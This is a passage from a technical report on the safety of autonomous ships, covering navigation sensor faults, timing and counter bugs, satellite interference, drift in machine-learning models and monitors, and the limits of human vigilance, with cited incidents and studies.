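The drift was hard to see during any one watch, but after a day it had added up to an error of about 12 miles, which was large enough to notice. The ship had a second position receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position after the grounding. The navigator expected the two receivers to agree to within a mile near Bermuda and to within about 500 metres near the American coast, so a single careful comparison on the second day would have exposed the fault.

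The officers had other checks available too, but several of them used the same false data:

| Check | Independent of the GPS receiver? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly position on the paper chart | No | Officers copied the coordinates from the GPS display |
| 200-metre position alarm | No, once the receiver was dead reckoning | It stayed silent |
| Loran-C | Yes | Nobody made a careful comparison |
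| Depth alarm | Yes | It was still on its harbour setting of zero, so it could not sound |
| First buoy of the traffic lane | Yes | The chief officer saw a different buoy on radar and did not confirm it by sight |
| Second buoy | Yes | The second officer did not see it but told the master that he had |
| Lookouts' reports of unexpected lights and of blue and white water ahead | Yes | The second officer took no action |
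| Radar | Yes | The one in use was on its 6-mile range, too short to show Nantucket Island |

The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. By then the gap should have been around 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

Coincidence also helped to hide the error. The first buoy appeared on radar at about the time, bearing and distance that the chief officer expected. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 15 miles from the one he was looking for, and glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it.

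The master visited or telephoned the bridge several times that evening and asked about both buoys. He also looked at the chart and the map on the radar screen, which agreed because both used the GPS receiver's positions. The GPS had been reliable for the officers for more than three years, so they may have seen no need for a second source.

At 10:25 p.m. on 10 June, *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB calculated that the depth alarm, if set to its usual 3 metres, might have given the second officer up to 40 minutes' warning.

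A logger at the back of the bridge had recorded the fault almost from the start. It printed the course and speed calculated by the GPS receiver. From early afternoon on the first day until after the ship had reached Boston, it printed a speed of 12.7 knots and a course of either 197 or 000 degrees, although the ship was steering about 336 degrees. Investigators later used the printout to establish when the signal had failed. A simple software rule comparing the logged course with the compass could have raised an alarm within minutes.

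### A clock error that grew with running time

Some faults depend on how long a system has been running since its last restart. Engineers can easily miss them because tests usually begin with a fresh start and end within hours.

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks incoming missiles by radar. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment someone switched it on. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert this count into seconds, using registers (small stores for numbers) that held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost a little less than a ten-millionth of a second on every count. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the total error was

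3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds

This matches the official figures in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), which also show how far the error displaced the radar's search area:

| Running time | Clock error | Shift of the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.003 s | 7 m |
| 8 hours | 0.028 s | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 0.069 s | 137 m |
| 100 hours | 0.343 s | 687 m |

After running for about 20 hours, the system could no longer track the target, which fell outside its search area. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when an Iraqi Scud missile arrived. The battery did not engage the missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

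The designers had expected the system to be mobile and to run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf War, the Army put batteries in fixed positions and left them on. American commanders decided against attaching data recorders because they feared one might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used recorders, and two weeks before the attack their data showed that the search area had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours.

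Army officials thought the Israeli case was unusual, because they assumed that other users did not run the system for so long. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. They could have calculated the limit from the Israeli data. The shift was 20 percent after 8 hours and grew in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 percent, the point at which tracking failed, after 20 hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

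Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock error to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day, but the battery's crew had no instructions on how often to do it.

### A counter that overflowed after 248 days

The Patriot's error grew steadily, so a recorder could detect it early. A counter that overflows shows no early error, because it counts correctly up to the largest number it can hold.

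Each generator on the Boeing 787 has a control unit. In laboratory tests, Boeing found that a software counter in these units overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, and that the unit then went into a failsafe mode and stopped supplying electricity. The US Federal Aviation Administration warned in an emergency rule (Federal Register, 2015) that if the four main units had started at the same time, all four would shut down together, whatever the aircraft was doing. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating current, and the crew could possibly lose control of it.

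The FAA did not give the size of the counter, but the number of days suggests it. A common type of 32-digit binary counter goes up to 2³¹ − 1. If it counts hundredths of a second, it runs out after

2³¹ / 100 = 21,474,836 seconds

21,474,836 / 86,400 = 248.55 days

The four generators were meant to back each other up, but the overflow was a common-cause failure. Physically separating the units would not have prevented it, because they all ran the same software and had started counting at the same moment.

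The rule required airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days. An airline that missed one restart but did the next on time would reach 240 days, just short of the limit, though the FAA may not have chosen the interval for this reason. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the restarts with a permanent fix, new software for the control units.

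A later 787 fault is closer to what happened on *Royal Majesty*. The aircraft's central computer system checks the age of messages on its data network so that old readings don't pass for new ones. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) warned that this check could stop working after 51 days of continuous power. This would have no immediate effect, but if a network switch also failed, the pilots could see wrong airspeed, altitude or engine readings displayed as valid. The FAA again ordered repeated restarts.

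Neither 787 rule describes an accident. Airliners seldom stay powered for 248 days, but a ship's control system easily could if its owner had no reason to switch it off in port.

### Checking one sensor against another

The most direct defence against a false reading is a second measurement that works in a different way. Satellite position, radar distance to a known headland and water depth come from different instruments, so a single fault is unlikely to distort all three in a way that still fits the chart. The NTSB thought *Royal Majesty* might not have run aground if the autopilot had automatically compared GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they disagreed.

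Somebody has to choose how large a disagreement sets off the alarm. Suppose that two healthy receivers differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 250 metres, and that software compares them every hour. For a drift of half a knot, or 926 metres per hour, the choice looks like this:

| Alarm limit | False alarms | Time for the drift to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | About 10 a day | 13 minutes |
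| 500 m | About 1 a day | 32 minutes |
| 1,000 m | About 1 in 22 months | 65 minutes |

The 250-metre figure is invented, but it fits the agreement that *Royal Majesty*'s navigator expected near the American coast. On an ocean passage, a limit of 1,000 metres would delay the alarm by about an hour and remove nearly all the false alarms. If an owner set the limit at 200 metres, the crew, ashore or aboard, would soon ignore the alarm.

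When two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which is wrong. With three, software can go by the majority, but it can then discard the correct reading if two of the three share a source. On a ship with two GPS receivers and one radar fix, the software would reject the radar fix whenever interference affected both receivers in the same way.

A plausibility limit is a cheaper check because it needs only one sensor. Software rejects any reading that is physically impossible or changes faster than the ship could move. This catches broken wires and sudden jumps but not a slow drift. Any speed limit wide enough to allow for real currents would have accepted the half-knot error. It also helps to flag readings that don't change, since a working sensor at sea rarely gives exactly the same reading for an hour.

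### Making a change of mode obvious

Dead reckoning is a sensible backup for a few minutes or even hours if someone knows it is in use. After the grounding, the NTSB recommended alarms that keep sounding until a person silences them. It also criticised the console where the watch officer normally sat, because its display looked the same whether positions came from satellites or dead reckoning.

A loud alarm loses its effect if it sounds too often. *Royal Majesty*'s officers had seen the letters SOL and DR many times during short losses of signal, and the NTSB thought they might have learned to pay little attention to them. The crew in a remote operations centre normally sees only the most critical information from each ship, so a mode change that doesn't count as critical may never appear on their screens.

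On a ship with nobody aboard, the software should also act on the change. For example, it could treat the ship's position as a circle that grows with the time since the last independent fix. If half a knot is a reasonable allowance for wind and current, the circle has a radius of 2 miles after four hours and 17 miles after 34. When the circle touches a charted danger, the ship slows down, sends a request for help or enters its fallback state. That state can't rely on holding position, because the ship would need to know where it is.

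None of this works if the receiver and the autopilot interpret the same signal differently. The NTSB thought a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part can fail and trace the consequences through the system, would probably have revealed the weakness. A technician could also have found it by unplugging the antenna in port and watching the autopilot's response. This is a proof test of the whole chain, and the owner should repeat it after every software update, since a new version on either device can bring the mismatch back.

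### Restarting on a schedule

A planned restart clears accumulated timing errors and resets counters, but it does not fix a biased sensor or a loose cable. It also works only if the owner knows how often to restart, which the Patriot's users did not. Boeing learned from a laboratory test how long its system could run without a restart, and after the war the Army ran an endurance test on the Patriot to look for other problems caused by long running times. A shipowner could ask the supplier for the longest continuous run it has tested, or keep a copy of the system ashore that has always been running longer than any ship's.

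Restarts are as easy to postpone as any other maintenance, particularly on a ship that seems to be working well. A computer may also restart with default settings, or fail to restart at all, so the work is best done in port. If the crew restarts all the duplicate units together, their counters start from the same moment, and the units will fail together if the crew misses later restarts. Restarting them a month apart would mean that an overflow disables only one at a time.

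### When every check uses the same satellites

Interference with satellite navigation has recently tested how independent a ship's instruments are. In March 2026, interference disrupted navigation on about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). Todd Humphreys of the laboratory said that many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, which is easy to jam or imitate. A second receiver of the same kind does not protect a ship against either form of interference.

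Hellenic Shipping News' *Case study for onboard safety meeting Grounding due to GPS jamming* describes a ship on which both GPS sets gave wrong positions at the same time. The officer on watch switched the electronic chart to dead reckoning and continued at full ahead towards the pilot station. He was too far from land for a radar fix and had to ask the local navy for the ship's position. The equipment did raise alarms, but for a while the officer had no independent instrument aboard that could replace GPS.

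A check can also lose its independence because of how it is set up. Ship's pilots often bring their own portable navigation units aboard. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* reports that a pilot had not configured his unit to work independently of the ship's position sensors. Australian investigators found that he and the bridge team were relying on GPS alone.

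*GNSS disruption at sea*, a guide from the insurer UK P&I Club, lists signs of interference that a bridge team can look for. The radar picture may not match the chart, the measured depth may differ from the charted depth, or the speed log may disagree with the satellite speed. The guide warns that partly wrong data can still look credible. These comparisons are useful only if the instruments are independent. According to GPS World's *RIN report how GNSS interference harms maritime safety*, the Royal Institute of Navigation found that radars, speed logs, ship's clocks and radios often take data from satellite receivers, although many don't need it for their main job. On such a ship, checking the speed log against the satellite speed might only compare the satellite data with itself.

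An owner can find these connections by switching off the satellite receivers in port and recording which other instruments change or raise an alarm. Any that do cannot serve as an independent check until someone removes the connection.

People in a remote operations centre also need an independent check on the ship's position. If their map shows only the position that the ship transmits, they are no better off than *Royal Majesty*'s master, who compared one copy of the GPS data with another. Sending the radar picture and the depth along with the position would let them check it. But the institute also lists satellite communications among the equipment that depends on satellite navigation, so interference could cut the link to shore just when the ship's position becomes unreliable.

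## Learned models that lose accuracy over time

The navigation faults described so far all involved rules that a programmer wrote. Autonomous ships also use machine learning, in which a computer fits a program, called a learned model, to examples. A learned model tends to work well in conditions that resemble its examples. But the ship, the traffic and the weather keep changing after training ends, and a model can still assign high confidence to its answers long after they have become inaccurate.

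### Where ships use learned models

Object detectors find vessels, buoys and other obstacles in camera images. Many classify what they find using a short, fixed list of categories. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation models on the bridge* that rare hazards, such as a fire or a flag warning of divers, are often not on the list.

Other models predict where nearby vessels will be in an hour, using the position, speed and course that each vessel broadcasts over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). In the engine room, a model can predict the readings that healthy machinery would give, so that condition monitoring can compare them with the actual readings. Similar models estimate fuel consumption for voyage planning.

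Vision-language models, a newer approach, learn from huge collections of images and text and can describe scenes that fit none of a detector's categories. Christensen and colleagues built a trial system to control a boat between an alert and the moment a remote operator takes over. Software marks several short paths over clear water on the camera image, and the model picks one or keeps the boat where it is. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower ones. In scenes with a fire, the system kept the boat further away than rules based on geometry alone. The whole system also worked in a field run on the water. These tests did not measure how it would perform after a year in service.

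### Three kinds of change

A model is trained on examples of inputs, x, and their correct answers, y. These examples reflect how often each input occurs, P(x), and which answer is correct for a given input, P(y|x). Either can change after training, and so can the model itself.

**Data drift** is a change in P(x). For example, a film of salt on a camera lens makes a buoy look unlike the buoys in the training images. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) explains that distant objects are affected first, because they cover few pixels and have little contrast to lose. A washer can clean the lens, but *SoildNet* (2019), a study of dirty cameras on cars, notes that the washer's water tank needs refilling. On a ship with nobody aboard, refilling it is another job for the port team.

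**Concept drift** is a change in P(y|x), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. Growth on the hull causes concept drift in a model that predicts how the ship will respond to its rudder. In *An innovative marine growth detection system for underwater gliders*, Anderlini, Alcaraz Real-Arce and colleagues (2021) deployed an uncrewed glider for eight days with attachments that imitated heavy growth. It lost speed and its rudder became less responsive. On a later 20-day run without the attachments, real barnacles grew on it.

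Large ships also slow down as growth builds up on their hulls. *Full-Scale CFD Analysis and Growth Dynamics Modelling of Soft Biofouling Effects* used five years of data from a container ship and estimated that growth added as much as 0.0014 to the hull's friction coefficient. The coefficient for a large, smooth hull is roughly 0.0015, so at its worst the growth nearly doubled the friction.

**Model change** comes from an update or from continued learning. Suppose a supplier retrains a detector on thousands of new pictures of kayaks. The new version finds kayaks more reliably but misses a type of unlit buoy that the old one found, even though the camera and the sea haven't changed. If the supplier hosts the model ashore, it could replace the model without anyone touching the ship.

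*Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) counts sudden changes as drift too, a broader use of the word than in maintenance. The remedy depends on the cause. A technician can clean a dirty lens, a change in how the hull handles requires cleaning the hull or refitting the model, and a bad update requires restoring the previous version.

Some concept drift is predictable enough to include in the model. *Ship Performance Monitoring using Machine-learning* (2021) gave a model an extra input for fouling that grows with time and resets to zero when someone cleans the hull. This works only if someone records the cleaning.

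### How much accuracy falls

No published study seems to have followed a learned model through years of service on an autonomous ship. Most of the maritime evidence comes from researchers who trained models on one part of a dataset and tested them on another.

In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) trained and tested models on 3.88 million records from a Canadian icebreaker, taken one second apart between August 2024 and June 2025. They scored each model by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. When they picked the test records at random, two models built from decision trees scored 0.99 and 0.98. When they trained on the earliest 80 percent of the records and tested on the rest, the same two kinds of model scored −0.36 and −0.10, which is worse than predicting the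 average every time.

The high scores were misleading from the start, so the drop from 0.99 to −0.36 does not mean that the models decayed in a few months. Records one second apart are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the test records into the training data, and a model that memorises them scores highly. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.80 on the random split and 0.84 on the later records. In a separate comparison on later data, a formula with three fitted numbers, based on speed and draft, also beat every tuned tree model that had the same inputs. An owner comparing suppliers should therefore ask whether the test data came from after the training period, since otherwise a high score may be a poor guide to accuracy next year.

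Moving a model to a new area can reduce its accuracy as much as the passage of time can. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026), in *Protocol before progress*, tested models that predict vessel movements from AIS data. Near Houston, they trained the models on one side of a line of longitude and tested them on the other. The one-hour error of a widely used model rose from 2.2 to 24.6 kilometres, because it used absolute positions and almost all the test positions lay at longitudes missing from its training data. The error of a smaller model that used distances from the vessel's own position rose only from 2.8 to 3.8 kilometres. With the widely used model, a ship could have the larger error on its first day on a new route, without any wear or neglect. Splitting the data by date had no consistent effect. It changed the error by 13 percent off Denmark and 2 percent off Texas, but each dataset covered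 only about a month.

*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) tested a system that recognises ships by small quirks in their radio signals, which can reveal a vessel broadcasting a false identity. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 1 is perfect separation of genuine and false signals and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.986 when test and training signals came from the same session, 0.962 when they were at least half an hour apart, and 0.956 after ten days or more. The groups of ships differed between these comparisons, so the figures show only a rough trend. The system still told ships apart well after ten days, but its original alarm threshold produced too many false alarms and needed resetting on fresh signals.

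Models outside shipping have lost accuracy faster. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on online forums fell from an AUROC of about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks without retraining. *DRIFT* (2026) found that detectors of web addresses generated by malware degraded within one or two years, even when their training data was recent. Forum users change their interests and malware writers try to avoid detection, but waves and buoys do neither, so these rates are a poor guide to how fast a ship's camera model would lose accuracy.

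### Language-model agents left running for months

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose an action, receives the result and then chooses again. No ship in service is known to be controlled by one. Agents are relevant here because each decision depends on a growing record of earlier ones, so their behaviour can change over a long run even if the model stays fixed.

The longest public example is four radio stations run by AI models. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Andon Labs gave each model the same instructions and 20 dollars, then let it choose the music and talk on air. One model stayed competent throughout. Another used the same catchphrase in 99 percent of its broadcasts for 84 days. A third repeated a weather message every three minutes, also for 84 days, which would come to about 40,000 times. When Andon Labs replaced that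 model with a newer version, only about 3 percent of the new version's messages contained any speech.

The experiment ran only one station per model, which is too few to compare the models' reliability. It does show that an agent can keep producing output every few minutes while doing its job badly. A program that counted repeated messages would have caught both loops on the first day, without having to judge the quality of the broadcasts.

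Tests in business simulations have become longer and harder. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents running a simulated vending machine sometimes misread the state of an order, then repeated themselves or gave up. These failures generally came well after the model's memory had filled, so a full memory did not directly explain them. The models were from early 2025 and are now far behind current ones. The successor, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a year of business with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents managed 20 machines and had to pay for each restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule for managing stock.

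Systems have a better record when people keep correcting them. Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase of a real shop run by one of its models, but its staff kept changing the setup during that phase, so this is evidence about a supervised agent. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives the most alarming figure in this field, a 42 percent fall in task success, but that figure is a projection from a simulation.

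When an agent's record grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that the summary can leave out limits the user set at the start. This could also happen on a ship. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five ways of shortening the record, using four advanced models, and none consistently beat the default summary on the tasks tested. A ship's designer can avoid relying on the summary by putting firm limits, such as a minimum distance from shore, in separate software that the agent can't override.

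### A cooling change that misled a motor monitor

The best evidence of concept drift on working ships comes from electric propulsion motors. In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, Tveten and Stakkeland (2024) used 162 motor-years of data from 45 motors on 15 ships. For each motor, they trained a model to predict winding temperature from power, speed, torque and cooling conditions. The monitor raises an alarm if the residual, which is the measured temperature minus the predicted one, stays high for long enough.

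On several ships the residuals suddenly shifted. On one motor their centre moved from zero to about −7 degrees. The cause was a maintenance job that had changed the cooling. The motors were healthy and now ran cooler, but the model still predicted the old temperatures. An overheating motor therefore had to warm up by an extra 7 degrees before the monitor detected anything unusual. Tveten and Stakkeland call this blinding. A change that makes motors run warmer causes false alarms instead.

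They then added simulated overheating faults, based on one actual fault, to the real data and compared three monitors. The first used the original model. The second subtracted a slowly updated average of past residuals, so that a lasting shift gradually disappeared. The third raised an alarm at 130 degrees. The faults ended in failure at 145 degrees.

| Motors after the change | Monitor | False alarms | Faults missed | Median time to detection |
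|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler (real change) | Original model | 4 | 6.9% | 82 minutes |
| Cooler (real change) | Corrected model | 4 | 3.0% | 73 minutes |
| Cooler (real change) | Fixed limit | 0 | 0% | 115 minutes |
| Warmer (simulated change) | Original model | 189 | 6.4% | 65 minutes |
| Warmer (simulated change) | Corrected model | 4 | 10.5% | 72 minutes |
| Warmer (simulated change) | Fixed limit | 1 | 0% | 98 minutes |

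The correction removed nearly all the false alarms and restored the early warning. The fixed limit caught every failure, but it typically gave 15 minutes' warning, compared with 42 to 56 minutes for the corrected model. The fixed limit and the corrected model work best together, particularly on a ship where someone ashore has to notice the alarm and decide whether to stop a motor. Tveten and Stakkeland caution that they could set the limit as low as 130 degrees only because they had detailed records of how the motors normally ran.

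A technician who changes the cooling knows that the temperatures will shift, but the monitor won't have that information unless the port team passes the job record to whoever maintains the model.

### Adding up small differences

A monitor that checks each reading separately will miss a small, lasting change. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the differences up:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

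Here x(t) is today's reading, μ is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, can't go below it, and sets off an alarm when it passes a limit h.

Suppose the readings are a motor's daily average residuals, measured in standard deviations from normal, so that μ is 0, with k set to 0.5 and h to 5. Over a week the readings are 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9, 2.1, 1.2 and 2.4. The sum is 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2, 2.8, 3.5 and 5.4 on successive days, so it passes h and triggers the alarm on the seventh day. No single reading reaches 3, a common limit for a one-day alarm.

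Douglas Montgomery's textbook *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control* gives average delays for this method with k at 0.5. The figures are for two sums running together, one watching for rises and the other for falls:

| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Average days to alarm, h = 4 | Average days to alarm, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 168 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 74 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 |
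| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. It delays the detection of a change of one standard deviation by only two days, but it delays the detection of a change of 0.25 standard deviations by more than two months.

These averages apply when each day's reading is independent of the last. At sea, a warm current or a week of headwinds can push many readings in the same direction, so false alarms will come more often than the table shows. An owner can set h by running the monitor on records from a healthy period and counting the alarms, as Tveten and Stakkeland did.

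### When the monitor relearns what is normal

A monitor with a fixed baseline will raise alarms after every legitimate change, as the uncorrected motor model did. Updating the baseline from recent readings can prevent these alarms, but the baseline may then adjust to a fault as well.

Suppose the monitor closes 1 percent of the gap between its baseline and the current signal each day, while a slowly clogging cooler moves the signal by 0.005 standard deviations a day. The gap stops growing when the daily correction equals the daily movement:

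0.01 × gap = 0.005, so gap = 0.5

After a year the gap is 0.49, and apart from day-to-day noise it will never pass 0.5. The true change by then is 365 × 0.005 ≈ 1.8 standard deviations, and it is still growing.

Suppose also that software averages the gap each month and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 1. The alarm would sound after seven or eight months with a fixed baseline, but with the moving baseline the chance of an alarm in any month stays below 1 percent, however long the cooler keeps clogging.

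A CUSUM does better. By Montgomery's figures, it would detect a lasting gap of 0.5 in about 38 days. But if the cooler clogs half as fast, the gap settles at 0.25 and detection takes 139 days on average. Shore staff who get such an alarm may find nothing wrong that week and dismiss it as false, since false alarms occur every 465 days on average.

Tveten and Stakkeland leave the most recent readings out of their monitor's drift correction, which stops the monitor from adjusting to a fault that develops over a few hours. This delay can't help with a fault that develops over months, because their method treats a smaller change that lasts more than a day as drift.

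They suggest limiting the size of the correction, which would help with slow faults. If the monitor in the example raised an alarm once its baseline had moved 1 standard deviation in total, it would do so after about ten months. Someone would then have to find out whether the cause was a harmless change or a clogged cooler.

Another protection is to keep the original model running alongside the corrected one. The original model's growing error measures how much the ship has changed from its starting condition. *Using machine learning for fault detection in lighthouse light sensors* (2024) used a fixed model in this way to detect a simulated fault, a shift in the recorded times in data from seven lighthouses. By the time the shift reached 15 to 20 minutes, the model's accuracy had fallen by at least 5 to 10 percent at every lighthouse.

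### Why a model cannot measure its own accuracy

Measuring a model's accuracy requires knowing the correct answers. A detector's own log can't supply them, because it shows an empty sea both when the detector misses an unlit barge and when there is nothing to find. Similarly, an alarm log looks the same whether a safety trip has failed or was never needed.

Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, but the score comes from the same training as the answer, so a model can give a high score to a wrong answer about an object unlike any in its training data. Software can check whether the inputs still resemble the training data, which may reveal a dirty lens. This check won't detect concept drift if the inputs look the same and only the correct answers have changed.

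A monitor's false-alarm rate is easier to measure than its ability to catch faults, because healthy days are common and faults are rare. An owner who tracks only false alarms may therefore wrongly conclude that the monitor is working. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a monitor for an industrial test plant that was trained on data from 2015 and performed much worse on data from later years. After recalibration with data from 2017, its false-alarm rate held steady on data from 2019, but it had not regained its ability to detect anomalies.

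Some of the predictions made by a ship's models can be checked without extra work. A vessel's AIS signal shows where it went an hour after the prediction, and a flow meter shows how much fuel the engine burned, as long as those instruments are right. Object detectors need a person or another sensor to check them. The images checked must include some in which the model found nothing, because a missed object leaves no other trace. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 percent of objects, somebody has to check 299 objects and find that it missed none.

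Loss of accuracy is hardest to check for in fault detectors. Tveten and Stakkeland described known faults in their motors as extremely rare and did not expect ever to have a large set of them. A monitor like theirs could run for years without encountering a real fault, so simulated faults are probably the only practical way to test it.

### Frozen, retrained and self-updating models

A frozen model stays as it was when the owner tested it, so its mistakes are repeatable and it can't learn from bad data from a broken sensor. But its accuracy depends on how much the world changes. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a widening gap between a model trained once in January 2012 and one updated every month.

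Retraining at intervals narrows that gap. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, the forum classifier's score jumped after each quarterly retraining. The malware detectors gained less, because even a recently trained version soon became outdated. Retraining can also introduce errors that are easy to miss. If a ship's cooling changed in June and the new training data runs from March to August, the model learns a mixture of two conditions and predicts neither well. If the data comes from a year in which a pump was wearing out, the model learns to treat the wear as normal.

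How often to retrain is something an owner can measure. *Drift Happens* (2026) does it with a forgetting curve. Train a separate version of the model on data up to each of several dates, test every version on each later period, and call the accuracy M(i, j) for training up to period i and testing on period j. The average accuracy after a delay of ℓ periods is then

F(ℓ) = average over i of M(i, i + ℓ)

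Averaging over many training dates keeps one unusually stormy month from being mistaken for ageing. If accuracy barely falls for six months and then drops sharply in the seventh, the owner has a reason to retrain twice a year. The method needs a long series of checked answers, which new ships don't have.

A self-updating model adjusts itself with each new example. *OML-AD* (2024) uses this approach to detect anomalies in changing data. The model responds faster than a retrained one, and nobody has to schedule the updates. But the model on board soon differs from the version that was tested, and every ship in a fleet ends up with a different one. It also needs correct answers to learn from. A detector that treats its own output as correct could learn to ignore the objects it has been missing.

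Tveten and Stakkeland's correction is a compromise that suits machinery because it keeps the main model frozen and changes only one number per sensor. Shore staff can record that number, plot it and set a limit on it, and a bad correction is easy to undo.

Object detection can't be corrected this way, because no single number can adjust for a new kind of vessel. It is safer to keep the model frozen between planned updates. Before each update, the supplier can run the new version on a fixed collection of difficult past scenes to check whether it misses anything the old version found. The new version can then run on one ship for a few weeks without controlling anything, while software records every disagreement between the two versions for a person to check. Scenes that both versions get wrong in the same way won't appear in that record, so the person also needs to check a random sample of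 the remaining scenes.

An update should go to one ship before the others, because a flaw installed across a fleet on the same day can lead to a common-cause failure. The old version should stay on board, ready to run, in case the link to shore is down when the new one fails.

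## People who watch automation that seldom fails

Nearly every safeguard described so far ultimately depends on a person to read an alert, compare two positions, or review images in which a detector found nothing. This work is dull because the automation is usually right, and people are bad at staying alert through dull work.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. She argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But nobody can watch a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour without losing attention. Taking over also requires skills that fade without practice, which the operator doesn't get while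 the automation does the work.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely take over. She also doubted the old remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Royal Majesty*'s officers recorded the ship's position every hour without noticing an error that grew to 17 miles.

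### How attention fades

Bainbridge's half-hour figure comes from Norman Mackworth, who studied why British radar operators missed submarines on long wartime patrols. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step per second. Twelve times each half hour it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key when they saw this. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

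Twelve events in half an hour is a lot for an autonomous ship, and rarer events are harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

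Trust in the automation adds to the problem. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied complacency, or checking a system less than its record justifies. Their volunteers steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel, and monitored software that was supposed to detect and correct engine faults but missed some of them. The volunteers caught only 33 percent of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, compared with 82 percent when it changed every ten minutes. People who only monitored the software caught nearly all of the faults it missed.

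That last result suggests that a remote operator should have no other work. But the sessions were short, and even the more reliable software missed about one fault in eight. Mackworth's volunteers had no other work, and their attention still faded.

Peter Hancock argued in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) that experimenters create much of the decline by making people stare at meaningless signals they didn't choose to watch. People at work can get up, talk and decide when to look. Mary Cummings and colleagues gave their volunteers more of that freedom in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). For four hours, the volunteers supervised a group of simulated uncrewed vehicles that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time,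 and the second-best did well by switching regularly between the screen and other things. Looking away need not harm performance if the operator looks back often enough.

People on watch at sea sometimes fail to monitor their instruments. The superyacht *Utopia IV*, travelling at about 20 knots, ran into the stern of a tanker doing 5 knots in the Bahamas. gCaptain's *Inadequate Lookouts Led to Collision Between Superyacht and Tanker in the Bahamas* reports that the NTSB thought it likely that nobody on watch on either vessel had looked at the radar in the 12 minutes before the collision. At those speeds, the tanker was three miles ahead of the yacht at the start of that period.

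Tiredness makes lapses more frequent. The freight ferry *Commodore Goodwill* collided with the fishing boat *L'Ecume II* off Jersey in 2022, and three fishermen died. Investigators from the Bahamas, where the ferry was registered, found that its shift patterns had left the crew short of sleep. Davies (2026) reports in *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse* that the investigators also found it had become normal on board to work without properly involving the lookouts.

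### Holding position on Lake Erie

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a USV operated by a research laboratory of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was holding position on Lake Erie, about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The vessel, a SeaTrac SP-48, was 4.8 metres long and shaped like a surfboard.

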